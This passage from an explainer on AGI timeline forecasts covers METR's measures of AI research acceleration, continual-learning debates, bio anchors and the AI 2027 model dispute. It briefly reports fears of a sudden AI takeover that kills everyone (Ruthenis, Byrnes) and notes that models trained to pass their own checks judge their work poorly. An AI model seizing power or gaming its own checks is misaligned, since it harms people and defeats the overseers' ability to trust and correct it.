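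Evidence about the cause is much harder to check than evidence about the pace. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. METR also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complex work.

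### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling research labour. If larger training runs and better methods each supplied half of past progress, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

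Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experimental compute matter equally, and the pace of new methods grows with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore be four to nine times as productive to double or triple that pace. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times.

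In 2023, Kokotajlo guessed that a remote AI engineer thinking ten times as fast as a person would speed up his team at OpenAI, and probably most of OpenAI's research, about tenfold. If Cotra's model is right, a similar increase in labour would make better methods arrive only two to three times as fast, so the loop Kokotajlo described would still exist but be much weaker than he expected.

Her estimate is also hard to reconcile with a strict planning bottleneck. By the formula above, a tenfold increase is possible only if the work that AI doesn't speed up took less than a tenth of researchers' time. Perhaps planning takes little time, or cheap experiments partly replace it, or AI now helps people plan even though it plans badly alone. Alternatively, the labour increase may be much less than tenfold.

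More experimental compute could make up the difference. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that when a company's researchers become more productive, it has a strong incentive to give them more compute. In Tadepalli's model, the pace of new methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI triples effective labour, methods arrive 1.8 times as fast. If experimental compute also triples, they arrive three times as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration was below half.

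METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but a company can shift compute to experiments without raising the total for training. If Tadepalli is right, AI did speed up research, but the loop depends on a growing supply of chips for experiments. That would make the short-timeline case more vulnerable to a slowdown in compute growth.

### Why did Google DeepMind report something different?

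Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

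However, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The remark, reported by The News International, did not include a measurement of how much faster the work had become.

The two statements can both be true. If ideas were getting harder to find, AI's help could have kept progress from slowing. Or AI's contribution may have grown quickly in the weeks between the two statements. But the October report is the stronger evidence, because it describes a measured trend and shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without a visible acceleration. The 88% figure points to a possible reason, which is that if researchers still have to guide most changes, their attention may limit the pace. Anthropic may have eased that limit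 more, or it may have increased the compute for its experiments faster, but outsiders can't tell which because of its redactions.

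## Why do others expect that an essential ability is missing?

Forecasters with long timelines often argue that AI models lack an ability that more scale won't supply. They most often name continual learning. A person who works on a project for six months gets much better at it, whereas a language model's parameters don't change as it works. It is unclear how far notes and regular retraining can make up for this. But even if AI needs a new idea, researchers could find it within a few years, and some of the people who most doubt scaling also fear a sudden jump in ability.

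### Does each model have a fixed limit?

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, argued in early 2025 that RL teaches a model to reason productively only up to a certain length. He had expected reasoning models to learn a compact, general method that would work for as long as a problem required. Instead, OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend the length. Ruthenis expected that more training would likewise give agents slightly longer horizons, at a cost that rose steeply, perhaps exponentially, but would never teach them to stay on target regardless of the field or the length of the task.

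METR's results don't fit the idea that the necessary compute grows exponentially with time horizon. If each extra hour multiplied the necessary compute by the same factor, steady exponential growth in compute would add the same number of hours every year. Instead, the best horizon rose from about 1 hour in February 2025 to 3.6 hours that August and about 12 in February 2026, and METR's update of November 2026 put it at about a working week, or 40 hours.

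A milder version of the argument still holds. Whitfill and colleagues found that each doubling of training compute multiplied the horizon by roughly the same factor. Progress can be fast this way, but each generation of models has to extend the horizon again, as Ruthenis said.

If models were acquiring a general ability to stay on target, later doublings should become easier. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, although the spread of RL and faster research could also explain this. A general ability should also make an agent's failure rate drop more steeply during a task, as it does for people. Ord found little difference in this drop between older and newer models, which supports Ruthenis's view, but Ord's analysis predates most of the models released in 2026.

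One reader of Ruthenis's argument suggested sorting long tasks by how easily a newcomer could take them over. If a stranger could continue the billing project after an hour with the previous engineer's notes, the project requires little accumulated understanding. The reader expected future models to manage such tasks, but to keep struggling with those that require combining many connected facts that appear nowhere on the internet. Ruthenis doubted that many real projects are so easy to hand over, and added that even when one is, the worker may not know which facts to keep. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) still counted the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

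### Why can't models learn on the job?

The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel argued for the importance of continual learning in a widely read June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He had spent more than 100 hours building small AI tools for his show, such as tools to tidy transcripts and choose clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, and they didn't improve with practice. His human editors did, because they noticed what the audience liked and thought about their own mistakes. When Patel wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions became useful after he had rewritten several paragraphs, but once the session ended, the model lost what it had learned.

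Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and writing instructions for the next one, who has never played. No student will learn to play from the instructions, however good they become. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even with more data about the jobs. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

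In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel adds that AI companies pay for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial spreadsheet. He argues that this spending would be pointless if models were about to learn such skills on the job. He also describes a dinner at which a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel answers that a job involves a hundred such judgements a day, many specific to one laboratory, and nobody can afford a training run for each.

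The argument from spending is the weaker one. As Patel acknowledges, teaching a common skill once is cheaper than having every copy of a model learn it separately, so a company might buy the environments even if its models learned well on the job. The biologist's example is harder to answer, because knowing how her laboratory prepares slides is useful only there.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why companies don't keep training a model while people use it. New training changes the same parameters that store old knowledge, and can erase much of it. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, for more than 35 years. In people, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes slowly. To limit forgetting in models, AI companies can mix old material into the new training, or use low-rank adaptation,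 which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Low-rank adaptation works for small changes but not for large new skills.

Google's Nested Learning, published in November 2025, lets some parts of a model change quickly while others stay stable. Its test model, HOPE, had at most 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method probably just made the model forget a little less. Google's tests also didn't cover learning new skills in real-world settings. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, was more hopeful, predicting that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

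### Can notes do the work of learning?

A model may not need to change its parameters if it can write down what it learns. In the billing project, a note that the finance department rounds each line before adding tax would save the next agent from repeating a mistake. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make this approach quite useful in 2026 and 2027. A reply to Patel's December essay, apparently by Kokotajlo, suggests that RL in enough varied environments could teach agents to work out unfamiliar situations as they go and keep notes for themselves.

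A model's notes can leave out important information. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together because the summary of their session omitted the reason for it. Models can also give a note too much weight. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note that Claude ignored. Both problems look fixable with better training.

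Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, raises an objection that better notes would not answer. He distinguishes keeping track of information from building new knowledge. He imagines training a model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model could not solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

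His reason is that a model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of earlier ones. The concepts of linear algebra also build on one another, so a reader must understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors. Because the parameters contain none of these ideas, the model has to build them up from scratch on every pass. Its written reasoning only adds more text that it must interpret in the same way. A student's brain, by contrast, changes over several weeks of study, so a sentence that was once meaningless becomes easy to read.

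One commenter replied that written reasoning can get around the limit on layers. A late layer works out an idea, the model writes it down in simple terms, and the early layers start from that explanation on the next pass. RL could train the model to write explanations that work for it, and to try another when one fails. Byrnes answered that this only produces a better textbook, and that no textbook is good enough. Nobody has run the experiment, but the commenter agreed that current models would fail it and that RL is an inefficient way to teach the skill.

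The commenter's other reply, which matters more for timelines, is that AI research may not need learning this deep, because fields such as statistics and deep learning already supply most of the concepts and many remaining improvements require little new understanding. Byrnes's own explanation of METR's results supports this reply. He argues that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of non-stop reading, could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. If so, long time horizons are weak evidence about whether models can learn, but a great deal of valuable work doesn't require that ability.

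In March 2026, Byrnes also cited a view among mathematicians that models had not yet invented useful new ways of thinking about a problem. By July, Wiblin listed AI breakthroughs on famous mathematical puzzles among the year's main evidence. A breakthrough can come from combining known concepts, so these don't refute Byrnes, but they do show how far a model can get that way.

Other researchers are trying to change the parameters with little computation. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that a model reading its context probably recombines ideas it already has, while learning in the parameters could form new ones. It adds that no frontier model could yet learn this way after release. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a method in which a second network reads a document and immediately writes a small update to the model's parameters. Byrnes thinks this method also falls short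 of what he means by continual learning, which is closer to how the game-playing program AlphaZero went from random moves to mastery.

### What if one lesson takes six months?

Long projects also provide very little feedback. Patel notes that an agent may have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. Suppose a model needs 10,000 attempts to learn how to run a six-month project. The attempts would take 5,000 years if made one after another. Ten thousand copies of the model could try at the same time, but someone would have to provide 10,000 projects. If the only feedback is whether each attempt succeeded, all the attempts yield at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of plain text.

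People learn from far fewer attempts than AI systems do. A manager may run ten large projects in a career, while DeepMind's AlphaStar studied 971,000 human games of StarCraft II before it started to improve by playing against itself. At ten minutes a game, that is more than 18 years of continuous play. A system that learns this slowly cannot learn month-long work by trial and error alone.

In a reply to Patel's June essay, Greenblatt doubts that human and AI learning differ in kind. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing what went well or badly, sometimes from a colleague's comment and sometimes by judging the result themselves. A company could train a model with RL on the same signals. He says this currently works less well for AI because models are worse at judging their own work, especially when training rewards them for passing their own checks, and because they learn less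 from each example. He considers both differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

With this kind of feedback, a six-month project offers hundreds of lessons instead of one, provided the intermediate judgements are sound. In the billing project, an engineer who runs the comparison after each batch learns about a rounding error within the hour. But if the engineer copies the records too early, that mistake may look like good progress for weeks. Greenblatt's reply is therefore most convincing for work that can be checked in stages, which is where agents already do best.

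Many copies of an AI can also share what they learn, an advantage no employee has. The reply to Patel's December essay describes a hypothetical large group of agents that studies its own failures, builds practice environments and retrains the model. The model might need 1,000 times as much data as a person, but with tens of thousands of copies at work it could still learn a new job faster. The reply gives war as an exception, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. The same problem affects projects that are rare or unlike others, including some of the research that would produce better AI.

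Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research before it learns as efficiently as the best people. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would equal about 3,300 lifetimes of brain activity, so a company that matched human learning efficiency at that scale could very quickly build a vastly superhuman system.

### Goals inside other goals

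Sceptics also say that AI lacks hierarchical planning, the ability to build and revise goals at several levels. In the billing project, the main goal is to change databases without changing any invoices. Copying the records is a subgoal, and choosing a quiet hour for the copy is a subgoal of that. While working on a detail, an engineer may find that a second program writes to the old database, and then have to reorder the whole project.

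Planning in levels makes good plans much easier to find. With three options at each of 16 steps, there are about 43 million possible sequences. If the planner first picks intermediate goals that divide the work into four stages of four steps, each stage has 81 sequences, so the planner has only 324 to check. This reduction depends on choosing good intermediate goals. Hierarchical RL tries to learn these goals along with the steps that reach them, but researchers have yet to make it work reliably across different kinds of tasks.

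Language models can also draw intermediate goals from the huge number of human plans in their training data. Agents can write an outline, break it into tasks and revise it after a failed test. They could hardly have written a C compiler without working at several levels of planning. Their failures seem to be worse at the higher levels. On METR's open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 chose poor measures of success, a mistake about the goal that careful work on the details could not repair. Laboratory planning tests seldom reveal such mistakes because the tests supply the goal.

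Ruthenis and his critics disagree about whether small improvements could close this gap. He wrote that nobody invented the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages. A reader replied by citing the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which programmers had made the training of a small language model 15 times as fast through 21 separate innovations. The contest shows how much small gains can add up when everyone can measure the result in minutes. Nobody has an equally good measure of how well an agent revises its goals, so small improvements to that ability may add up more slowly.

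### How long does a new idea take?

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander argues that even if the sceptics are right and AI needs a new idea, the wait would not necessarily be long. He applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nine years ago, so by this rule the median wait for an equally important idea is nine years. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it is 16 years.

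The usual mathematical form of the rule, which matches Alexander's figures, is:

chance that the next idea arrives within x years = x / (x + T)

T is the number of years since the last idea of that size.

| Last comparable idea | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (T = 9) | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning (T = 16) | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

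Alexander stresses the first column, since a 25% chance within three to five years is too large to ignore. By the same formula, the last column gives a 25% chance that the wait will exceed 27 or 48 years. The result also depends on how many ideas are missing. If AI needs two ideas as big as the transformer, and researchers look for both at once and find them independently, the median wait rises from 9 years to about 22. Sceptics who list continual learning, hierarchical planning and several other unsolved problems can therefore accept Alexander's rule and still expect a long wait.

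Alexander thinks the rule is, if anything, too pessimistic, because the number of AI researchers has grown very quickly and AI may soon help them. It took five years to get from the transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they already have the computing power to try the next idea at full size. He also expects them to turn to new ideas only when scaling stops working, so the lack of a successor so far is little evidence of how hard it would be to find one.

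Patel finds it very implausible that AI will supply the missing idea itself. He asks how an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn could solve a problem people have been working on for most of a century. The reply to his December essay is that AI only has to speed up ordinary research. If continual learning is 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, agents that do nearly all the coding and help analyse experiments might cut that to between one and three years. Research would have to go about five times as fast, far more than the doubling METR estimated at Anthropic.

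### Doubting scale and fearing a sudden jump

Ruthenis's scepticism about scaling doesn't reassure him. In early 2025, he guessed that the missing insights would take 5 to 15 years, and thought the final step might be only a slight change to the design of language models. He expected that, by default, the resulting AI would kill everyone within a year. His range begins in 2030, earlier than the dates given by some forecasters with much more faith in scaling.

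Byrnes holds a similar combination of views. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a new kind of AI might need only 0 to 30 person-years of research to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the same progress takes millions of person-years. His view of continual learning partly explains the difference. He thinks a system that really learns can become more capable just by running longer, without another invention at each stage.

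Past progress in machine learning has been more gradual than this. A reader of Ruthenis's essay pointed out that language models' rate of improvement at predicting text less than doubled around the time the transformer arrived, while a takeover within a year of the new idea would require about an eightfold increase. Patel also expects gradual change, in which a company first releases a limited form of continual learning and its competitors soon copy and improve it.

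### What did 475 AI researchers say?

People often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence as evidence that experts reject scaling. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds worked in academia and a fifth in companies. About a fifth were students.

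The 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the question about AGI, the 76% would be about 110 to 130 people out of 150 to 170. People with strong opinions about AGI may also have been more likely to choose that topic.

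The question was whether current approaches are enough, and it gave no date, so a respondent who expected a new approach in 2028 and one who expected it in 2090 could both have answered "very unlikely". It also left "current AI approaches" open to interpretation. Researchers might disagree, for example, about whether a language model that retrains itself every night on its own work is a current approach or a new one. The question also didn't cover whether AI could automate AI research before it reached AGI.

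The report lists long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events as weaknesses of existing systems, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. This was the judgement of the 24 researchers who wrote the report, not a result of the survey. They worked on it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the best agents had time horizons of about two hours or less.

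### A late date based on money and chips

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) bases his long forecast mostly on trends in revenue and computing power rather than on a missing ability. His median estimate is that AI will take about 20 years to automate all remote work, and he gives a 30% chance that it will happen within 10. In the 2023 dialogue, he had listed abilities that AI might still lack in 2033.

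Erdil estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year from work that can be done remotely. If revenue at the chipmaker Nvidia kept growing at its earlier exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow as the industry gets larger, as it did for internet companies after 2000, and suggests that the growth rate might fall by about 30% with each doubling of revenue. If revenue has to double seven times and the first doubling takes a year, the whole process takes seven years at a constant growth rate. It takes 26 years if the rate falls by 30% with each doubling, because each doubling then takes 1.43 times as long as the one before.

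His argument about chips does depend partly on long tasks. He writes that computers are billions of times as fast as people at arithmetic, but less than ten times as fast at work that requires an agent to search and make decisions. He therefore expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it replaces. He estimates that all human brains together perform nearly 10²⁵ operations a second, about 2,000 times as many as all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could at the end of 2024. With spending of $10 trillion a year and falling prices, he estimates that data centres would pass the human total within 20 years.

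Short-timeline forecasters reply that AI will speed up its own development long before it can do every remote job. Erdil gives only about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will become ten times as fast within a decade without a large increase in computing power. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a doubling, well short of a tenfold increase.

Recent revenue growth challenges Erdil's forecast more directly. In July 2026, Wiblin reported that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised 8,400%. At that rate, its revenue would exceed the output of the world economy in 2028. Growth that fast can't last until then, and one company can grow by taking customers from others, whereas Erdil's forecast concerns the whole industry. He wrote that he would be surprised if the industry's revenue kept doubling every year for eight years.

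## How does a view about planning turn into a date?

To get a date, a forecaster chooses a level of ability that AI must reach and estimates how fast AI is approaching it. Researchers can measure the recent pace, but the required level is mostly a judgement. The forecaster's view about planning affects both that judgement and whether they expect further progress to get easier or harder.

### Compute and the effective horizon

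Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The "anchors" are quantities from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs, that serve as starting points. The estimates to which Cotra gave the most weight use this formula:

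training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. A model of that size needs K × P^α training examples, where K is about 1,700 and α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience in each example. Epoch AI describes it as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts text gets this feedback almost at once, but a model that runs a company might need years of experience.

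The effective horizon length is how long it takes to get useful feedback during training. Cotra had to assume a value for it, whereas METR measures its time horizon on finished agents.

One case Cotra considers is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. It has 3 billion parameters and performs 10¹¹ operations per second, and each training example requires an hour of play. The formula implies that training would take about 6.5 × 10¹⁰ examples and 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If each example required only a minute of play, training would take a sixtieth as many operations.

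For transformative AI, Cotra considered every effective horizon from one second to several years plausible, and called the choice of horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimates ranged from about 10³¹ operations for short horizons to 10³⁸ for long ones.

Suppose two forecasters agree on everything except H. One chooses 32 seconds, the middle of Cotra's short range, and the other chooses 9 hours, the middle of her medium range. The second forecast requires 1,000 times as much compute, or about ten doublings. Cotra assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years, and that spending would eventually double every two years. Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year, so the second forecaster's date is almost eight years later. A horizon of one year would add at least another eight years, and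 more once spending reached Cotra's limit of 1% of the largest economy's output.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Recent estimates of compute and efficiency imply growth of 15-fold a year, which would make up a 1,000-fold difference in compute in about two and a half years. As long as that growth lasts, the same disagreement about planning produces a smaller difference in dates than it would at the rate Cotra assumed.

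Cotra gave reasons for both long and short horizons. TAI would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over many generations, so it might take months or years of experience to tell which of two models learns better. But people can reward behaviour that usually brings benefits later, as adults do when they praise children for brushing their teeth. Long-term skills may also need few examples. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 beat human players with a horizon of only about two minutes, because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy over the whole game.

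Cotra also considered training on a mixture of task lengths. In one calculation, a share q of the training data covers skills that take one second, the same share of the remainder covers skills that take ten seconds, and so on up to 32 years. Lowering q from 80% to 20% raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which requires about 150,000 times as much compute. On Cotra's trends, that adds a delay of 13 years.

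### A test of the horizon assumption

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, tested whether the data needed for training grows in proportion to the horizon. They used RL to train small networks to label handwritten digits, with a reward for each correct label. They artificially lengthened the horizon by having the training algorithm credit each reward to earlier labels as well, although only the latest label had earned it. The horizon h ranged from 1 to 256 labels.

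The number of labels a network had to attempt before it reached 99% accuracy closely followed this formula:

attempts = a + b × h

The fixed part, a, is the number of attempts needed to learn the task when feedback is immediate. The other part, b times the horizon, is the number needed to work out which action led to the reward. Suppose a is 1 million and b is 10,000. Lengthening the horizon from 1 to 100 roughly doubles the total, from 1.01 million attempts to 2 million. Lengthening it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the total by about 50, to 101 million. Cotra's formula would give a 100-fold increase both times.

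Hilton and colleagues wrote that their result "validates and refines" Cotra's analysis. Her assumption holds when the horizon is long enough to make the fixed part negligible, but they were unsure whether this is true of any realistic task. If the fixed part is large for office work, a company could move from hour-long to week-long training tasks without needing much more data, which would favour short timelines.

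The experiment left out much of what makes long projects hard. The digits arrived at random, so a wrong label had no effect on what the network saw next, whereas copying the records too early in the billing project affects all the later work. The networks also didn't have to find a successful approach by exploring.

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind used small training runs in two games to predict the results of runs with up to 100 times as much compute. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites Hilton and colleagues to support adjusting the length of a language-model agent's training attempts to its ability. Predictable results in games don't establish how much training is needed to learn work whose outcome appears after months.

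### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

Newer forecasts often start from METR's time horizons, so forecasters don't have to guess H. The simplest version needs a current horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time.

The invented forecasters Ines and Tomas started from a horizon of 16 hours, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives as the top of the range of METR's original tasks. Reaching one working year from there takes seven doublings, and reaching three takes about 8.6.

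| Doubling time | Months to a one-year horizon | Months to a three-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 25 | 31 |
| 7 months | 49 | 60 |
| 12 months | 84 | 103 |

Tripling the required horizon adds 6 to 19 months, while using the slowest doubling time instead of the fastest adds five to six years. But the required horizon could be off by far more than a factor of three. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether AC would need 100 years. The second is 1,200 times as long as the first, a gap that would take about three years to cover at the fastest pace in the table and ten at the slowest.

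If 80% horizons are a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as METR found in 2025, a forecaster who requires 80% reliability rather than 50% will predict a date 8, 16 or 28 months later, depending on the doubling time.

The doublings may also get easier. If the first takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take:

3.6 × (1 − 0.9⁷) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 19 months

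If each takes 10% more time instead, the total is 34 months.

| Input | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Current horizon | METR's tests, with wide uncertainty for the best models |
| Past doubling time | METR's tests, but the result depends on the period chosen |
| Future doubling time | Judgement about compute, methods and research speed |
| Whether doublings get easier | Mostly judgement |
| Required horizon and reliability | Judgement |

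### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

If the first doubling of the horizon takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 36 months. The projected horizon therefore becomes infinite after three years, so any requirement is met by then. The starting horizon also has little effect on the date. If the best agent had a horizon of 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, it would reach one working year in 31 months instead of 19. With a constant doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add three and a half years.

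The AI Futures Project argues for such a curve on the grounds that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must reach infinity by the time such an AI arrives, if one ever does. This argument doesn't show when the trend will start to steepen, or how quickly. Horizons could grow at a constant rate until they reach a century and only then speed up.

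The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* relied heavily on faster-than-exponential growth. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the computational physicist titotal (2025) objected that the arguments for this curve were conceptually flawed and that the model left out many important variables. titotal also found that the version labelled exponential was not really exponential. A more elaborate version estimated the gaps between benchmarks and real work, but titotal considered it worse than the simple one. The forecasters released an updated model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied.

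The forecasters replied that the model was imperfect, partly because they had limited time, but still the "least bad" one available. Publishing it let others examine their reasoning and improve on it. titotal wanted a model to have a strong conceptual basis or a record of matching real data before anyone used it to make decisions.

Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* praises the critique and treats the faster-than-exponential curve as suspect, but argues that flawed models can still be useful. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to different views about how closely a model must match past data, and finds some of titotal's demands excessive. A good match would not settle the dates, because two curves can fit the same past results and then diverge. But if a forecaster cannot justify a curve from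 theory either, the dates depend on the forecaster's intuition.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model and acknowledged several errors. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software efficiency would permanently grow twice as fast, which ignored that ideas get harder to find. A bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before AI could fully automate coding. And the model counted only labour as an input to better methods, leaving out the compute that experiments need.

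With Lifland's numbers, the new model put the arrival of the superhuman coder almost five years later than the old one did. About two of those years came from the smaller effect of AI on research. Revised parameters, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for experimental compute each added about one more year. These corrections changed the forecast more than new evidence about AI did. The new model still assumes faster-than-exponential growth by default, though users can switch that assumption off.

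### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates AI progress over time in a loop:

1. It starts with projections of a leading company's compute and research staff.
2. Labour and experiments produce better methods. Multiplying the resulting efficiency by training compute gives effective compute.
3. A curve fitted to METR's results converts effective compute into a time horizon.
4. AC arrives when effective compute reaches the amount that corresponds to the required horizon.
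5. As effective compute grows, AI automates more coding, which adds to the research labour in step 2.

An invented example shows how the steps interact. Suppose the best horizon today is 40 hours, AC requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, and each doubling of the horizon takes four times as much effective compute. AC then needs 2,500 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, that takes 2.9 years. If growth slows to fivefold a year, it takes 4.9 years.

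Now suppose each doubling requires 10% less growth in effective compute (on a logarithmic scale) than the one before. AC then needs only about 500 times today's effective compute and arrives in 2.3 years at the faster rate. In this model, the horizon grows faster than exponentially with effective compute, so a shortage of chips can still delay AC, as in the formula of Whitfill and colleagues.

The shape of the curve matters less when progress is already fast. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's settings gave AC in 2029. With purely exponential growth and his other numbers unchanged, the date moved to 2034. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date came forward to 2030.

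To convert extra code into faster research, METR (2026) uses a standard economic formula:

research speed-up = M^β

M is how many times as much code researchers produce with AI, and β is the share of their time they spent coding before AI. If they spent half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, research speeds up by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If research instead needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, it speeds up by a factor of only 1.8.

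After AC, the arrival of SAR in the model depends on research taste. Someone who expects AI to remain weak at open-ended judgement would assume that research taste improves more slowly, which delays SAR but not necessarily AC. In August 2026, AI Futures Project forecasters cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste. Lifland responded to P-Zero's work by raising his estimate of how fast this skill improves, although the tasks had checkable answers and so left out the judgements that are hardest to score.

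The AI Futures Project bases only some of the model's numbers on data and describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. In December 2025, Lifland set his date for AC about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo added one year to the model's date.

### What horizon does an Automated Coder need?

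In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought AC required from three years to one. The AI Futures Project said he did this because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. Reaching a horizon one-third as long takes about 1.6 fewer doublings, which saves about six months at a doubling time of four months. Kokotajlo also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which would save another ten months over seven doublings.

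Opus 4.6 contributed to both changes. Its measured horizon supported a faster trend, and its usefulness persuaded Kokotajlo that AC needed a shorter horizon. This isn't necessarily double counting, because an agent can be more useful than its horizon suggests. But the second change was a judgement about what coding jobs require, which METR's chart doesn't measure directly.

METR explained in January why it is hard to measure how much a longer time horizon speeds up research. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work that AI automates. An agent with twice the horizon may need half as many interventions, but its failures will probably be more complex and take people longer to fix. To estimate the speed-up, a company would need records of how long people spend writing instructions, waiting, checking the results and coding by hand.

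In February 2026, Kwa proposed a simpler model with eight parameters and no time horizon. It assumes that AI automates a growing share of AI research tasks as effective compute rises. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. Under Kwa's range for the steepness of this curve, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

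Going from 50% to 99% on the same curve requires compute and software combined to grow between about 1,000-fold and 240-million-fold. At Kwa's starting rate of 13-fold a year, that takes between 2.7 and 7.5 years, not counting any speed-up from automation. A forecaster who thinks planning and judgement will be hard to automate would choose a value near the slow end of that range.

In Kwa's model, the median date for 99% automation was late 2032. METR cautioned when it published the model that the parameters were basically educated guesses. The forecast depends on how quickly AI will take over the remaining tasks, rather than on which horizon AC requires. That speed is also hard to estimate, but it is closer to what a company can observe.

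### Why the August 2026 version added two other measures

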